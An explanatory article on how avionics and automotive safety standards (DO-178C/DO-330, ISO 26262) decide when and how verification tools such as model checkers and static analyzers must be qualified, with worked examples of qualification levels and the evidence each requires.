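# Qualification of verification tools in safety-critical certification standards

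## What is tool qualification, and when is it required?

Tool qualification is the process by which an engineering team shows that it can rely on a software tool, for a given use in a given project, without checking the tool's output. It is used in industries where a software fault can kill people: civil aviation, the car industry, railways, industrial plant and nuclear power. Engineers in these industries use tools at nearly every step, including to generate code from diagrams, compile it, test it, and search for errors that tests would probably miss. A fault in one of these tools can introduce an error into the product or leave an existing one in place. Each industry's safety standards therefore set out when a team may rely on a tool's result and what evidence it must gather first.

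Almost any program that engineers use on other software counts as a tool. DO-330, the avionics standard on tool qualification, covers programs that "help develop, transform, test, analyze, produce or modify another program", its data or its documentation, according to the scope statement reprinted in the GlobalSpec standards catalog. This includes compilers, code generators, test tools and programs that track changes.

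### Certification and qualification

Regulators certify aircraft, not tools. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015) defines certification as a regulatory authority's legal recognition that a product, service, organization or person complies with the requirements. In US aviation law, "product" means only an aircraft, an aircraft engine or a propeller, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2003) noted in an order on approving software, so a compiler is not a product. Regulators approve even flight software only as part of the aircraft, engine or equipment in which it runs.

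The difference also has a practical basis, because a tool can hurt a passenger only through what a team does with it. One team may use a test tool as its sole check on the flight controls, while another runs the same tool and then repeats the work by hand. The regulator would learn little about either aircraft from a general verdict that the tool is "safe". So DO-178C, the main avionics software standard, ties qualification to the project. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies that publish the standard, quotes its definition of qualification as the process necessary to obtain certification credit for a tool "within the context of a specific airborne system". Certification credit means that the regulator accepts certain objectives of the standard as met because the team used the tool.

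Vendors sell ready-made packages of documents and test cases, which save a good deal of work but do not complete the qualification. The software company MathWorks tells customers in its *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)* that the kit does not "prequalify" anything and that each project must carry out its own qualification. Other industries use the word "qualification" differently. The Forum for Aeronautical Software warns that in IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, the term describes a level of quality that a tool has to reach before anyone uses it.

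Aircraft regulators care about tools because much of the evidence for safe software is evidence about how people made and checked it. DO-178C sets objectives, 71 of them for the most critical software by Cofer's count, and lets the applicant choose the methods. In Cofer's sketch, the applicant then explains which tool the team used for which objectives, why the team considers the tool acceptable and why it thinks its thousand tests are sufficient, and, "almost incidentally", presents the test results. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, recognizes both DO-178C and DO-330 in its official guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). Neither standard is strictly compulsory, but an applicant who proposes another route must show that it gives an equivalent level of software safety and get the agency's approval for it.

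### Ranking software by the harm it could do

The amount of work depends on what would happen if the software failed. In aviation, a safety assessment of the whole system comes first. It classifies the possible failures by severity, and that severity fixes the minimum level for the software. Other industries have their own scales:

- Software levels A to E, in DO-178C for aircraft, rank software by the worst consequence of its failure: catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) or no effect on safety (E).
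- Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) A to D, in ISO 26262 for road vehicles, rank safety requirements by how badly a failure could injure people, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well the driver could control it, with D the strictest.
- Safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, in IEC 61508 for industrial plant and in the railway standard EN 50128, rank safety functions by how dependably they must work, with 4 the strictest.

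Level A is the highest level in avionics, whereas ASIL A is the lowest ASIL in the automotive standard.

### The rule that triggers qualification

A tool might replace some of the work that the standard has people do. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, describes the sequence for DO-178B, and its successor, DO-178C, keeps the same outline. Engineers derive high-level requirements from what the system must do. They use these to work out low-level requirements and a software architecture, then write source code, build the executable program and load it into the target computer. Each step produces an artifact (a set of requirements, a design, a piece of code), which the team must verify both on its own and against the artifact it came from. Reviews give a qualitative judgment of correctness, analyses give a repeatable one, and tests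 exercise the executable program.

A team must qualify a tool when the tool eliminates, reduces or automates one of these required processes and nobody verifies the tool's output. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, the tool doesn't need qualification if the team uses it for something that no objective covers. It also doesn't need qualification if the team claims credit for using it but independently verifies its output.

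Typical aerospace projects do not qualify their compilers, even though a compiler fault could corrupt any instruction the aircraft executes. The team tests the compiled program, and those tests check the compiler's output. Similarly, a code generator that turns diagrams into source code for level A software needs no qualification if engineers review the generated code against the diagrams, but it needs the most demanding kind if they skip that review.

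A reviewer can verify generated code by reading it, but a checker that reports "no error found" gives a reviewer almost nothing to read. Confirming that the report exists and has the right date confirms nothing about the software. For such tools, the forum therefore also requires the independent verification to include confirmation of the activity that the tool was eliminating, reducing or automating. In practice, someone has to repeat the tool's work by other means, which removes most of the reason for using the tool. Qualification therefore matters much more for verification tools than the rule's modest wording might suggest.

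Qualification aims, in Cofer's summary, to establish confidence at least equivalent to that of the process the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. If a tool takes over a review that two engineers used to do by eye, the team has to show that the tool deserves as much confidence as the review did, not that it is free of faults. Cofer complained to researchers who build mathematical verification tools that they imagined a far stricter requirement than the one in force. The organizers of a 2015 research seminar concluded from the same observation, in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* (2015), that making qualification needlessly expensive could do more harm than good, since engineers would give up tools that find real errors.

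### Inserting an error and failing to detect one

A code generator can insert an error into the product because its output becomes part of the product. A verification tool only examines artifacts and cannot change the software, so the worst it can do directly is pass an artifact that contains the defect it was meant to detect. This is a miss, and the miss rate is the share of defective artifacts that the tool passes.

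The opposite mistake is a false alarm, in which the tool reports a defect that isn't there. False alarms cost money because engineers spend time investigating them, and if they happen every day, people may begin to dismiss real warnings. Still, somebody looks at each alarm, so the mistake tends to be discovered. When the tool misses a defect, nobody looks for it, because the tool was meant to replace that check. Qualification is therefore concerned mainly with misses.

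The number of defective artifacts that a verification tool lets through depends on both its miss rate and how many defective artifacts it is given. Suppose a team submits 1,000 artifacts, 20 of them defective, and the tool passes 2 of the 20, a miss rate of 10 percent. If 200 of the 1,000 were defective, the same tool with the same miss rate would pass 20.

Formal methods use mathematical proof instead of sampling and are intended to produce no misses. Brown and colleagues, who reported on the drafting of the avionics supplement for these methods (now DO-333), defined their most important property, soundness: an analysis is sound if it never asserts that a property is true when it may not be true. Soundness concerns only misses, so a checker that rejected every program would be sound but useless.

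The Schloss Dagstuhl organizers point out that a method can be sound for one type of problem and unsound for another. For instance, a method that treats numbers as unlimited in size is reliable for ideal arithmetic but not for a processor whose counters wrap round to zero. Even when the method is sound, the tool may not be, because programmers can make mistakes when they implement it. DO-333 requires applicants to show that the method is sound, but Cofer explained that the committee left the soundness of the tool to tool qualification.

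### An example: the modes of a flight guidance system

A flight guidance system compares an aircraft's position and motion with what the crew has asked for, and computes pitch and roll commands to reduce the difference. How it does this depends on which modes are active. The modes for steering left and right may be roll hold, heading, navigation, approach and go-around. The mode logic is the part of the software that decides which of them is active, based on the switches the pilots press and signals from other equipment. Cofer and Miller, in *DO-333 Case Studies*, used a two-channel system of this kind to show how formal methods could produce certification evidence. NASA commissioned the study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012.

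Suppose the mode logic is level A software, and one of its requirements is that exactly one steering mode is active at any time. If no mode is active, nothing is steering, and if two are, the system has two sets of rules for a single roll command. The diagram in Cofer's talk shows how the designers meant to satisfy this requirement. The heading, navigation and approach modes each send a "deactivate" signal to the other four modes when they become active. If an engineer leaves out the signal from heading to navigation, the logic still works in nearly every situation, but when a pilot selects heading while navigation is active, both modes end up active.

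Testing might catch this error, but it cannot show that the requirement always holds. The mode logic in the diagram takes 24 inputs. If each is either on or off, a single step has 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) possible combinations, and the outcome also depends on which modes were active before. Brown and colleagues point out that a finite set of tests usually cannot verify a requirement containing "always" or "never".

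A model checker is a program that can explore every behavior allowed by a mathematically precise model of the system to see whether a given property ever fails. If the property fails, the model checker produces a counterexample, a specific sequence of events leading to the violation. For example, navigation is active, the heading switch is pressed, and both modes are then on. If the model is too complex, the tool may run out of capacity and give no answer.

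Whether the model checker needs qualification depends on how the team uses these answers. If engineers use it to find and fix errors during design, and reviewers later carry out the full review without relying on it, the team claims no credit for the tool and does not need to qualify it. Counterexamples raise no difficulty either, because an engineer can replay the sequence on the model and see whether both modes really come on.

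If the team wants to drop the review, however, it must qualify the tool. DO-178C has an objective that low-level requirements comply with high-level ones, and here the mode logic model serves as the low-level requirements. If the team uses the tool's result of "true" as its evidence that the model meets the one-mode requirement, and no one confirms that result by other means, the tool has automated a required activity and its output goes unverified. Qualification is then required even if the same version, on the same computer, needed none during the evening runs. The amount of evidence required depends on a further classification, which runs from TQL-1 to TQL-5 in avionics and from TCL1 to TCL3 in the car industry.

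The rule for when a tool needs qualification does not depend on who produced the artifact. It had little reason to when RTCA issued DO-178C and DO-330 in December 2011, because engineers wrote the requirements and drew the mode diagrams, sometimes with a code generator further down the line. The Schloss Dagstuhl organizers could describe tools as automating work that is "complex and error-prone if performed by humans", and the standard of equivalent confidence compares a tool with that same human work. An AI system can now draw the mode diagram. Under the rule, that system may need no qualification if the team verifies its output, but the team then relies on the model checker and other verification tools to catch its errors. Regulators came to accept the evidence used to qualify those tools when engineers made the artifacts and the mistakes in them, which leaves open whether the same evidence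 is enough when an AI system makes both.

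## How does avionics set the level of evidence for a verification tool?

Avionics engineers have had rules for qualifying tools since December 1992, when the standards body RTCA published DO-178B. The standard had two classes of tool, based on the harm an error in the tool could do. Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, quotes the definition of a development tool as one "whose output is part of airborne software and thus can introduce errors". The other class, verification tools, could miss errors in the software but not add them.

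The tool's class determined most of what the team had to show. A development tool had to satisfy the same objectives as the flight software it helped to produce, and it had to work under both normal and abnormal conditions. For a verification tool, the team only had to show that it complied under normal conditions with its Tool Operational Requirements, in which the user states what the tool must do in the project. The evidence required for a verification tool was the same at every software level, from A to D.

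Because of this gap, teams seldom qualified development tools. DO-178B already required them to verify the result of each development step, and Kornecki points out that verifying a tool's output took much less effort than qualifying the tool. Vendors also tended to treat their translation algorithms as trade secrets, so teams lacked the design data needed for qualification.

### Why the committee replaced the 1992 rules

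RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee to revise the standard. According to slides from the avionics company Rockwell Collins (2012), the committee started in 2005, planned to finish in 2008, and was instructed to change the core document as little as possible. It delivered DO-178C and DO-330 in December 2011.

By then the tool rules had known faults. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, a guide that engineers from Airbus and the tool vendor AdaCore contributed to or reviewed, finds that the old text contradicted itself about the Tool Operational Requirements. One passage treated them as the equivalent of the software's own requirements, and another as the system requirements from which software requirements normally follow. The FAA's *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013), the circular that first recognized the new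 documents, reports that gaps and ambiguities in DO-178B as a whole had led the agency to write special papers for individual projects to explain what it expected.

The committee also wanted engineers to use more tools. According to Pothon, it reasoned that automated tools may be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis, so the standard should encourage them as long as they meet the test of equivalent confidence. This reasoning also applies outside aviation, and a vendor may sell the same tool to several industries, so the committee put the qualification rules in a separate document that other industries could adopt.

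Section 12.2 of DO-178C determines whether a tool needs qualification and, if so, at which of five Tool Qualification Levels, from TQL-1 (the most evidence) to TQL-5 (the least). DO-330 then lists the objectives for each level. Another industry could write its own version of section 12.2 and use the same lists. DO-330 looks much like DO-178C because the committee started from the older text, but it has eleven tables of objectives instead of ten. The additional table, T-0, lists the objectives that the tool's user, rather than its developer, typically must meet.

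### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C no longer uses the names "development tool" and "verification tool" in its rules, although engineers still do. Section 12.2.2 has three criteria instead, which Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, sets out as follows:

- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output is part of the airborne software and which could therefore insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates a verification process, and so could fail to detect an error, when the team also uses its output to justify eliminating or reducing something else. This may be another verification process or a development process that could affect the airborne software.
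- Criterion 3 covers a tool that could fail to detect an error within its intended use, when criterion 2 does not apply.

The criterion and the software level together determine the qualification level:

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (catastrophic) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B (hazardous) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C (major) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
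| D (minor) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), which replaced the 2013 circular, and EASA's matching guidance both list these values in a table that converts the old classes into the new criteria.

Criterion 1 carries over the old class of development tools, and Pothon calls the code generator its principal and perhaps only example. Criteria 2 and 3 split the old class of verification tools. A program that checks source code against the project's coding standard falls under criterion 3 if the team claims credit only for the objective that source code conforms to standards. A program that turns test cases into step-by-step test procedures also falls under criterion 3, even though it produces something, because the procedures are not part of the airborne software, so an error in them can cause the team to miss a defect but cannot introduce one into the aircraft.

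The criterion 3 column has the same level in every row, so a tool that checks flight control code, where a missed defect could bring down the aircraft, needs the same level of evidence as a tool that checks software whose failure would only inconvenience the crew. A code generator would need TQL-1 for the flight control code and TQL-4 for the less critical software.

### Criterion 2: using one check to drop another

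Suppose a team has a proof tool that checks whether source code complies with the low-level requirements. Engineers would normally review the code to check this, and would also test the compiled code against the same requirements. If the team uses the tool in place of the review but still runs the tests, criterion 3 applies, because the tool replaces only the activity it automates.

Now suppose the team drops unit tests for code that a tool has proved correct, arguing that they are pointless. Lawford's *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards* gives this as an example of criterion 2. The tool examined only the source code, but the tests would have run the executable program. In Pothon's formulation, the team is claiming credit for objectives beyond the data the tool directly verified.

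The criterion also covers dropped development work. For instance, a team might omit a run-time check for division by zero because a static analyzer, a program that examines code without running it, reports that the divisor can never be zero. The analyzer has still added nothing to the software, but the aircraft now flies without a safeguard because of the analyzer's report. EASA's guidance recommends that teams consider run-time protection for level A and B software, since relying on static analyses alone "may not be appropriate".

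At levels A and B, moving from criterion 3 to criterion 2 raises the requirement from TQL-5 to TQL-4. Pothon insists that the committee did not mean to prevent such uses, and describes two options for a team that lacks the evidence for TQL-4. The team can qualify the tool at TQL-5 and limit its claim to the artifact the tool checks, which means restoring the unit tests. If the tool is commercial, the team can instead produce the missing data itself.

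An applicant can also ask the regulator for a lower level. According to an explanatory note in DO-330, the request should consider how significant the claimed credit is and how likely it is that other activities would have caught the same errors. DO-178B had a similar note that was difficult to apply, and Pothon was unsure whether the new one would work any better.

At levels C and D, the distinction does not change the amount of evidence required. A team that uses a proof tool to drop tests of level C software must qualify the tool to TQL-5, just as it would if it kept the tests.

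### What a team must do at TQL-5

Most verification tools need only TQL-5. The model checker from the flight guidance example illustrates the steps for setting the level. The team wants to use it in place of a review of the mode logic.

The team first establishes that the tool needs qualification and at what level, and records this in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, the document in which an applicant tells the regulator how it intends to comply. At TQL-5, the tool does not need a separate plan. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) lists what the main plan should contain, including an overview of the tool and its interfaces, the evidence the team will produce and who is responsible for what. The plan should also describe how the team will ensure that the tool is deterministic. DO-178B defined this as giving the same output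 for the same input in the same environment, and Kornecki observes that the definition does not depend on how the tool arrives at its output. For example, if a model checker makes random choices during its search, the team might fix the starting value of its random number generator.

Next, the team writes the Tool Operational Requirements, which need to cover only the functions the team will use. For the model checker, the requirements might specify the kinds of diagram it accepts and require it to report "false" whenever the model can reach a state with two active steering modes. They might also require it to report "no answer", and never "true", when it runs out of memory.

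The team then installs the tool on the computers where engineers will use it and tests it there against these requirements. Cofer describes the expected evidence as test cases that demonstrate compliance. One test could check that the tool rejects the diagram with the missing "deactivate" signal from heading to navigation. Another could use the corrected diagram to show that the tool does not reject everything.

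A tool may pass all these tests and still be unsuitable because its requirements left something out. DO-330 therefore adds validation, which DO-178B did not spell out. The team reviews whether the operational requirements are complete and relevant to the credit it is claiming, and runs the tool to see whether it meets the project's needs. For example, if the requirements cover only on/off signals but the real mode logic contains a timer, validation should expose the problem.

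The team must also analyze the tool's known problems, a new objective in DO-330 that applies at every level. If users have reported that the model checker mishandles timers, the team has to decide whether this limits what the team can claim. Pothon concedes that the analysis may be difficult without data from the vendor, but the committee wanted it because a known limitation might reduce the credit given to the tool.

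Finally, the team identifies and archives the tool's exact version and configuration. Quality assurance staff confirm that the work followed the approved plans. They also conduct a conformity review, which Lawford explains as a check that the team is using the tool correctly and that the tool produces what the team needs.

This evidence can be modest and specific, as it is for an emulator, a program that imitates the aircraft's computer so that engineers can test without the real hardware. According to Pothon, the team may run a representative set of tests on both the emulator and the real computer and compare the results. If they match, the team can run further tests of that kind on the emulator alone. It gets no credit for emulator tests whose results might differ on the real computer.

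None of these steps requires the team to measure the tool's miss rate, and a modest test suite provides only a little evidence about it. Suppose the team plants 50 defects in various models and the model checker finds them all. Even if those defects were a random sample of the ones engineers make, a tool with a miss rate of 5 percent would find all 50 about one time in thirteen (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). Planted defects are rarely a random sample, because people plant the defects they can think of.

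### Why the committee kept TQL-5 low

According to Pothon, a team can complete every step of TQL-5 without any data from the tool's developer, such as source code, design or test results. Pothon explains that the committee intended to keep the rigor of the old rules for verification tools and not "raise the bar", because stricter rules would have stopped people from using the tools. The committee meant the new text to be clearer without demanding more activities or data.

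The level above is quite different. Lawford reports a count of the objectives by Nick Tudor of the company D-RisQ, who found 14 at TQL-5:

- 6 on the operational requirements and the installation of the tool
- 4 on dealings with the regulator
- 2 on quality assurance
- 2 on configuration management

TQL-4 has the same 14 objectives and 24 more, for a total of 38. Most of the additions arise because someone must derive detailed Tool Requirements from the operational ones. These must describe everything the tool does, including functions the team will never use. They also require a standard for how to write them, reviews, and evidence that the tool complies with them. TQL-4 also requires some description of the tool's architecture. Normally only the developer has this information, so a vendor's refusal to share it can rule out TQL-4 unless the team can produce the missing information itself.

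Tudor's count stops at TQL-4, and Lawford adds only that the higher levels "pile on more". One example concerns external components, which are software that the tool relies on but its developers did not write, such as routines for handling files. At TQL-1 and TQL-2, reviewers must check that the tool's design identifies these components correctly. At TQL-1, the developer's tests must also exercise every function of those components that the tool uses. Tudor counts 38 objectives for TQL-4, little more than half of the 71 that Cofer counted for level A software. By that count, Cofer overstated the requirements for TQL-4 when telling researchers that a tool at any level from TQL-1 to TQL-4 must satisfy essentially the same objectives as the safety-critical software itself.

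Even TQL-5 qualification may achieve little, depending on the tool. Pothon's paper on dissimilar tools gives the example of "diff", a common type of program that lists the differences between two files. Teams use it to compare new test results with old ones. In theory it should be qualified because it could miss a difference, but Pothon argues that qualification would not really increase confidence, because the tests would be unlikely to find an error that so many users had not. Regulators have sometimes accepted two unqualified comparison tools in place of a qualified one. Pothon's argument is much weaker for a specialized model checker with a few dozen users, because the team's own tests may be among the most careful that anyone has run on the kinds of model it uses.

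### The flight guidance model checker under both criteria

The mode logic in the example is level A software, and the model checker has returned "true" for the requirement that exactly one steering mode is active. Suppose the team uses this result to replace the review of the mode logic model against the high-level requirements. Engineers still review the source code and test the compiled program by selecting heading while navigation is active and checking that navigation switches off. The tool falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5.

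If the team then drops these tests because the model checker has already covered every possible combination of switches, the tool falls under criterion 2 and needs TQL-4. The tool version, the model and the result are unchanged, but the team must satisfy 24 more objectives because it now uses the result to justify skipping the tests.

TQL-4 does not entitle the team to drop the tests, either. Pothon describes its objectives as the minimum for claiming confidence in such a tool. The team would still have to persuade the regulator that a fact about the model holds for the executable program too, and the model checker has no information about what the programmers or the compiler did afterwards. (DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, has its own requirements for proof-based evidence.)

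If the mode logic were level C software, both uses would need TQL-5.

### Earning more credit through service history

A team without the developer's data may still be able to reach TQL-4 by using service history, a record of how the tool has performed in use, which Section 11.4 of DO-330 allows. Applicants find it very hard to get credit for service history with flight software, but Pothon thinks tools may be a more promising case and outlines how it could work.

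The team first qualifies the tool at TQL-5 under criterion 3 and keeps all its other checks. Over the following projects, it records what each check finds. If a later activity, such as a set of unit tests, has never found an error in anything the tool had passed, the team can propose to drop that activity and support TQL-4 with the original TQL-5 evidence and the service record.

This is a sensible way to find wasted effort, but the inference has two weaknesses. If unit tests found nothing in 300 proved modules, there may have been nothing to find, or the tests may miss the same defects as the proof tool, and the record would look the same either way. The record also covers only modules that the team's own programmers wrote during those years. If the team changes who or what writes its code, the new code may contain other kinds of defect, and the old record would be poor evidence that the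 tests are redundant.

### Requalifying after a change

A new project can reuse a tool's earlier qualification only if the tool's version, operational requirements and computing environment are the same, and the project needs the same TQL or a less demanding one.

If only the environment changes, for instance when the company buys new workstations, the user can handle the change alone. According to Pothon, the team need only show that the developer's test environment still represents the one in which engineers use the tool, and reconsider its own verification and validation. If the tool itself changes, even in a small update, the team must analyze the effects and decide which tests to repeat. EASA's advice on modifying software includes new tool versions, and new ways of using an existing tool, among the changes whose impact the applicant should assess.

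The FAA and EASA agree on separate rules for tools that teams qualified under DO-178B. These rules matter because aircraft programs last for decades. If a verification tool needs TQL-5 under the new table, the team can keep using its old qualification process, with an impact analysis after any change. If the tool now falls under criterion 2 for level A or B software, the old evidence is not enough and the team should requalify it under DO-330. This is the only case where the new standard is clearly stricter for verification tools.

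### Who checks the tools that check the tool?

Developers build a model checker with a compiler and test it with other tools, any of which could be faulty. Under DO-178B, development tools had to meet the objectives for flight software. Those objectives included the rules on tool qualification, so the rules also applied to the tools used to build and test each development tool, and so on.

DO-330 limits the regress of qualifying tools that are used to develop or verify other tools. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) quotes the rule. If a tool could insert an error into the tool being qualified, and nobody verifies its output, it needs the same TQL as that tool. If it could only fail to detect an error, it needs TQL-5. Pothon notes that Criterion 2 has no counterpart for these tools, so using one check on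 a tool to justify dropping another check does not raise the required TQL.

The forum adds that the rule applies only when the tool being qualified is at TQL-1 to TQL-4. Suppose the flight guidance team needs TQL-4 for its model checker and uses a script to compare the qualification test results with the expected results. If no one verifies the script's output, the script needs TQL-5, but the tools used to build it need no qualification. If the model checker itself needs only TQL-5, the script needs no qualification either. A fault in the script could then hide a fault in the model checker, which could hide a fault in the mode logic. The standard allows this risk at TQL-5, where it relies on the quality of the operational requirements and on how well the tests represent real use.

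### Do the verification steps back each other up?

The committee bases its case for criterion 2 on a general principle of DO-178C, which Pothon describes as a requirement for "multiple verification filters". Reviews, analyses and tests each miss some errors, but an error has to get past all of them to reach the aircraft. A team that uses a proof tool to justify dropping its unit tests removes one of these filters, claiming that the proof tool already catches the errors those tests would find. This is a stronger claim than that the tool does its own job well, so it needs stronger evidence.

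The same principle makes TQL-5 easier to accept for a tool that checks level A software under criterion 3. The tool may miss an error, but the later filters are still in place.

The strength of this reasoning depends on how much the filters overlap. Let *m* be the tool's miss rate and *t* the share of those misses that the tests also miss. Out of *D* defective artifacts, *mD* get past the tool and *tmD* get past both. In the earlier example, the tool passed 2 of 20 defective artifacts. If *t* is 20 percent, an average of 0.4 get past both. Without the tests, five times as many would get through, and the tool's miss rate would have to fall from 10 to 2 percent to make up for it. If *t* is 100 percent, the tests catch nothing that the tool missed, so dropping them lets no more defective artifacts through.

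*t* is likely to be low for some errors, because a model checker examines a diagram, a code review examines source code and a test exercises the compiled program. Errors introduced by the compiler do not exist until after the proof, so tests are the first filter for them. DO-178C requires engineers to run selected tests on the target computer because some errors appear only there.

For errors in the requirements, *t* may be close to 100 percent. Suppose the high-level requirements specify the wrong mode to resume when the pilot switches heading off. The model checker proves that the model follows the requirements. A tester who works out the expected result from the same requirement will record a pass. Reviewers who compare the code with the low-level requirements will find that it matches. All three checks work as intended but miss the error, because none of them tests whether the requirements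 are right. Only a reviewer who questions the requirements themselves, or someone who notices the odd behavior in a simulator or an aircraft, would catch it.

In a paper on dissimilar tools, Pothon counts two tools that check the same thing as dissimilar only if someone has taken measures to prevent the same error from appearing in both. The developers can work separately, or the tools can use different technical approaches. The tools must not share components such as code libraries, and even writing both in the same programming language may disqualify them, since they would then depend on the same compiler. Pothon suggests that two tools that meet these conditions at TQL-5 could replace one at TQL-4 for a criterion 2 use in level A or B software. This is a personal view. The Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed the subject but could not agree and dropped it.

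Pothon allows no credit for combining unqualified tools, because any number of zeros still adds up to zero. This rule is clear for assigning credit, but it doesn't describe how many errors the tools find. Pothon accepts that using several tools can help to find defects, and two unqualified tools that fail in unrelated ways may well catch more errors than one qualified tool does.

The table of levels classifies each tool separately, by what the team drops because of it, and does not account for overlap between tools. A team could use a model checker in place of the design review, a static analyzer in place of much of the code review and an emulator in place of many tests on the real computer. Each would fall under criterion 3 and need only TQL-5, on the assumption that the other checks would catch what it missed. But those checks would also be TQL-5 tools, qualified without any data from their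 developers, and two of them might share a library that misreads the same kind of diagram. The three criteria would not raise the level of any of them. The regulator would see all three tools in the same certification plan and could object, but it would have to notice the overlap itself.

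## How do ISO 26262 and other industries' standards set it?

In the avionics table, a checker's level does not depend on how well the rest of the project would catch the errors it misses, but in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, this is the most important factor. The rules on tools are in clause 11 of Part 8, "Confidence in the use of software tools", in the current edition (ISO, 2018). The committee adapted the series from the industrial standard IEC 61508, but the two treat tools quite differently.

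Clause 11 applies when a task that the standard requires relies on a tool and nobody examines or verifies the relevant output at that step. The avionics rule is similar, but it requires TQL-5 for a checker that replaces a review, even if the team later tests the software thoroughly. A car maker's team can take later tests into account, and if they are very likely to reveal the errors the checker misses, the checker needs no qualification.

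### Tool impact and tool error detection

The team gives each use of a tool two ratings. Tool impact (TI) records whether the tool could do any harm. In *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch reduce this to whether a failure of the tool can put a safety-related fault into the product and whether it can lead the team to overlook one. If the answer to both is no, the use is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2, so a team that cannot answer has to assume the worse class. Compilers and checkers both fall under TI2, although they fall under different criteria in avionics.

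Tool error detection (TD) records how confident the team is that something in its process will prevent the tool from malfunctioning or detect the wrong output:

- TD1 means a high degree of confidence.
- TD2 means a medium degree of confidence.
- TD3 covers all other cases, including those where the team doesn't know.

The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
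|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

In ISO 26262, a tool at TCL1 needs no qualification and a tool at TCL3 needs the strongest. Avionics numbers its levels in the opposite order, so TQL-1 is the most demanding.

Specialists label the scale in opposite ways. Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, labels TCL1 "low confidence" and TCL3 "high confidence", while *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, a guide from Siemens, a vendor of chip design tools, reverses the labels. They agree about the rule, but Bagnara is referring to the confidence that the tool must earn, and Siemens to the confidence that the team already has because of its other checks.

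This confusion affects what people buy. Siemens reports that advertisements describe tools as having "achieved" a TCL, and that customers think TCL2 is safer than TCL1 because it involves more work. Neither makes sense, because a TCL classifies one use of a tool in one process. A vendor can't know how well a customer's later tests would catch the tool's errors, so Siemens thinks vendors will struggle to justify claiming TD1.

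The table does not use the ASIL, so, as Lawford points out, a tool's TCL is the same whether it checks ASIL A or ASIL D software. The ASIL matters only in the next step, when the team chooses how to qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3.

### The four qualification methods

ISO 26262 lists four methods and grades each one by ASIL as highly recommended, recommended, or neither recommended nor discouraged. For a tool at TCL3 on an ASIL C or D project, Bagnara gives these grades:

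- Increased confidence from use, which relies on a record of successful earlier use, is recommended.
- Evaluation of the tool development process, which examines how the vendor built the tool, is recommended.
- Validation of the tool, which means testing it against its specification, is highly recommended.
- Development in accordance with a safety standard, in which the vendor builds the tool much as it would build safety-critical software, is highly recommended.

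The methods are alternatives, and a single one may be sufficient. Under ISO's general rules for reading such tables, the team applies an appropriate combination, should prefer methods with a higher grade, and must explain why its choice is sufficient. Siemens warns that some methods do not suit the higher ASILs, so a company working at ASIL B that expects to reach ASIL D should plan for the stricter grades from the start.

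Siemens reports that the 2018 edition no longer highly recommends development to a safety standard for tools at TCL2. Siemens relies on validation, which remains highly recommended for the strictest ASILs. It argues that an audit of a vendor's process is only indirect evidence because people do not always follow the process. The objection is fair, although Siemens has an interest in promoting the method it chose.

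Validation must take place in the user's own environment with the exact configuration that the project uses. Bagnara, who is also the chief technology officer of a company that makes a static analyzer, uses the programming language C to show why. The 1999 version of C leaves 112 details to whoever writes the compiler. If each had only two options, there would be 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, possible variants of the language. One of these details is whether an ordinary character variable can hold a negative number. If the compiler allows it but the engineer has set up the analyzer to assume the opposite, even an analyzer that works correctly may approve code that uses a negative number to look up a table entry.

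Bagnara estimates that validation takes thousands of tests for a program that checks the MISRA rules (a widely used set of restrictions on C) and tens of thousands for a compiler. A good qualification kit from the vendor can cut the effort by a factor of ten to a hundred.

Relying on a record of use costs less, but the record is difficult to interpret for a verification tool. In the talk *IEC 61508*, EL-Sayed (2024) calculates how much failure-free use a company needs before accepting software on its history. If failures arrive at random with an average gap of *tₐ* hours, the chance of seeing at least one within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/*tₐ*). For this to reach 95 percent, *t* must be about 3*tₐ*, so a claim that software runs for a million hours between failures needs about three million hours without a failure. By the same reasoning, a team that wanted 95 percent confidence that a checker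 gives a wrong "pass" at most once in 1,000 uses would need about 3,000 passes, all correct. But the team would have to know that they were correct, and usually nobody checks. Users tend to complain when a compiler crashes or produces a broken program, but a checker can miss defects without anyone reporting a failure.

### One static analyzer at TCL3 and at TCL1

Suppose a team is writing steering assistance software at ASIL D. It uses a static analyzer to look for places where the program writes outside the bounds of an array, which can silently overwrite other data, such as the steering angle. The analyzer reads the source code and prints warnings.

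The analyzer's impact is TI2 because it can fail to report a real fault, even though it cannot change the code and so cannot introduce one.

Next, the team lists what could go wrong. Wildmoser and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The team can go through the tool's internal functions, or it can apply guide words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong" to each part of the tool's output. For the list of warnings, "too few" means a miss and "too many" means a false alarm. "Wrong" might mean that a warning points to the wrong line, so an engineer looks at harmless code and dismisses the warning.

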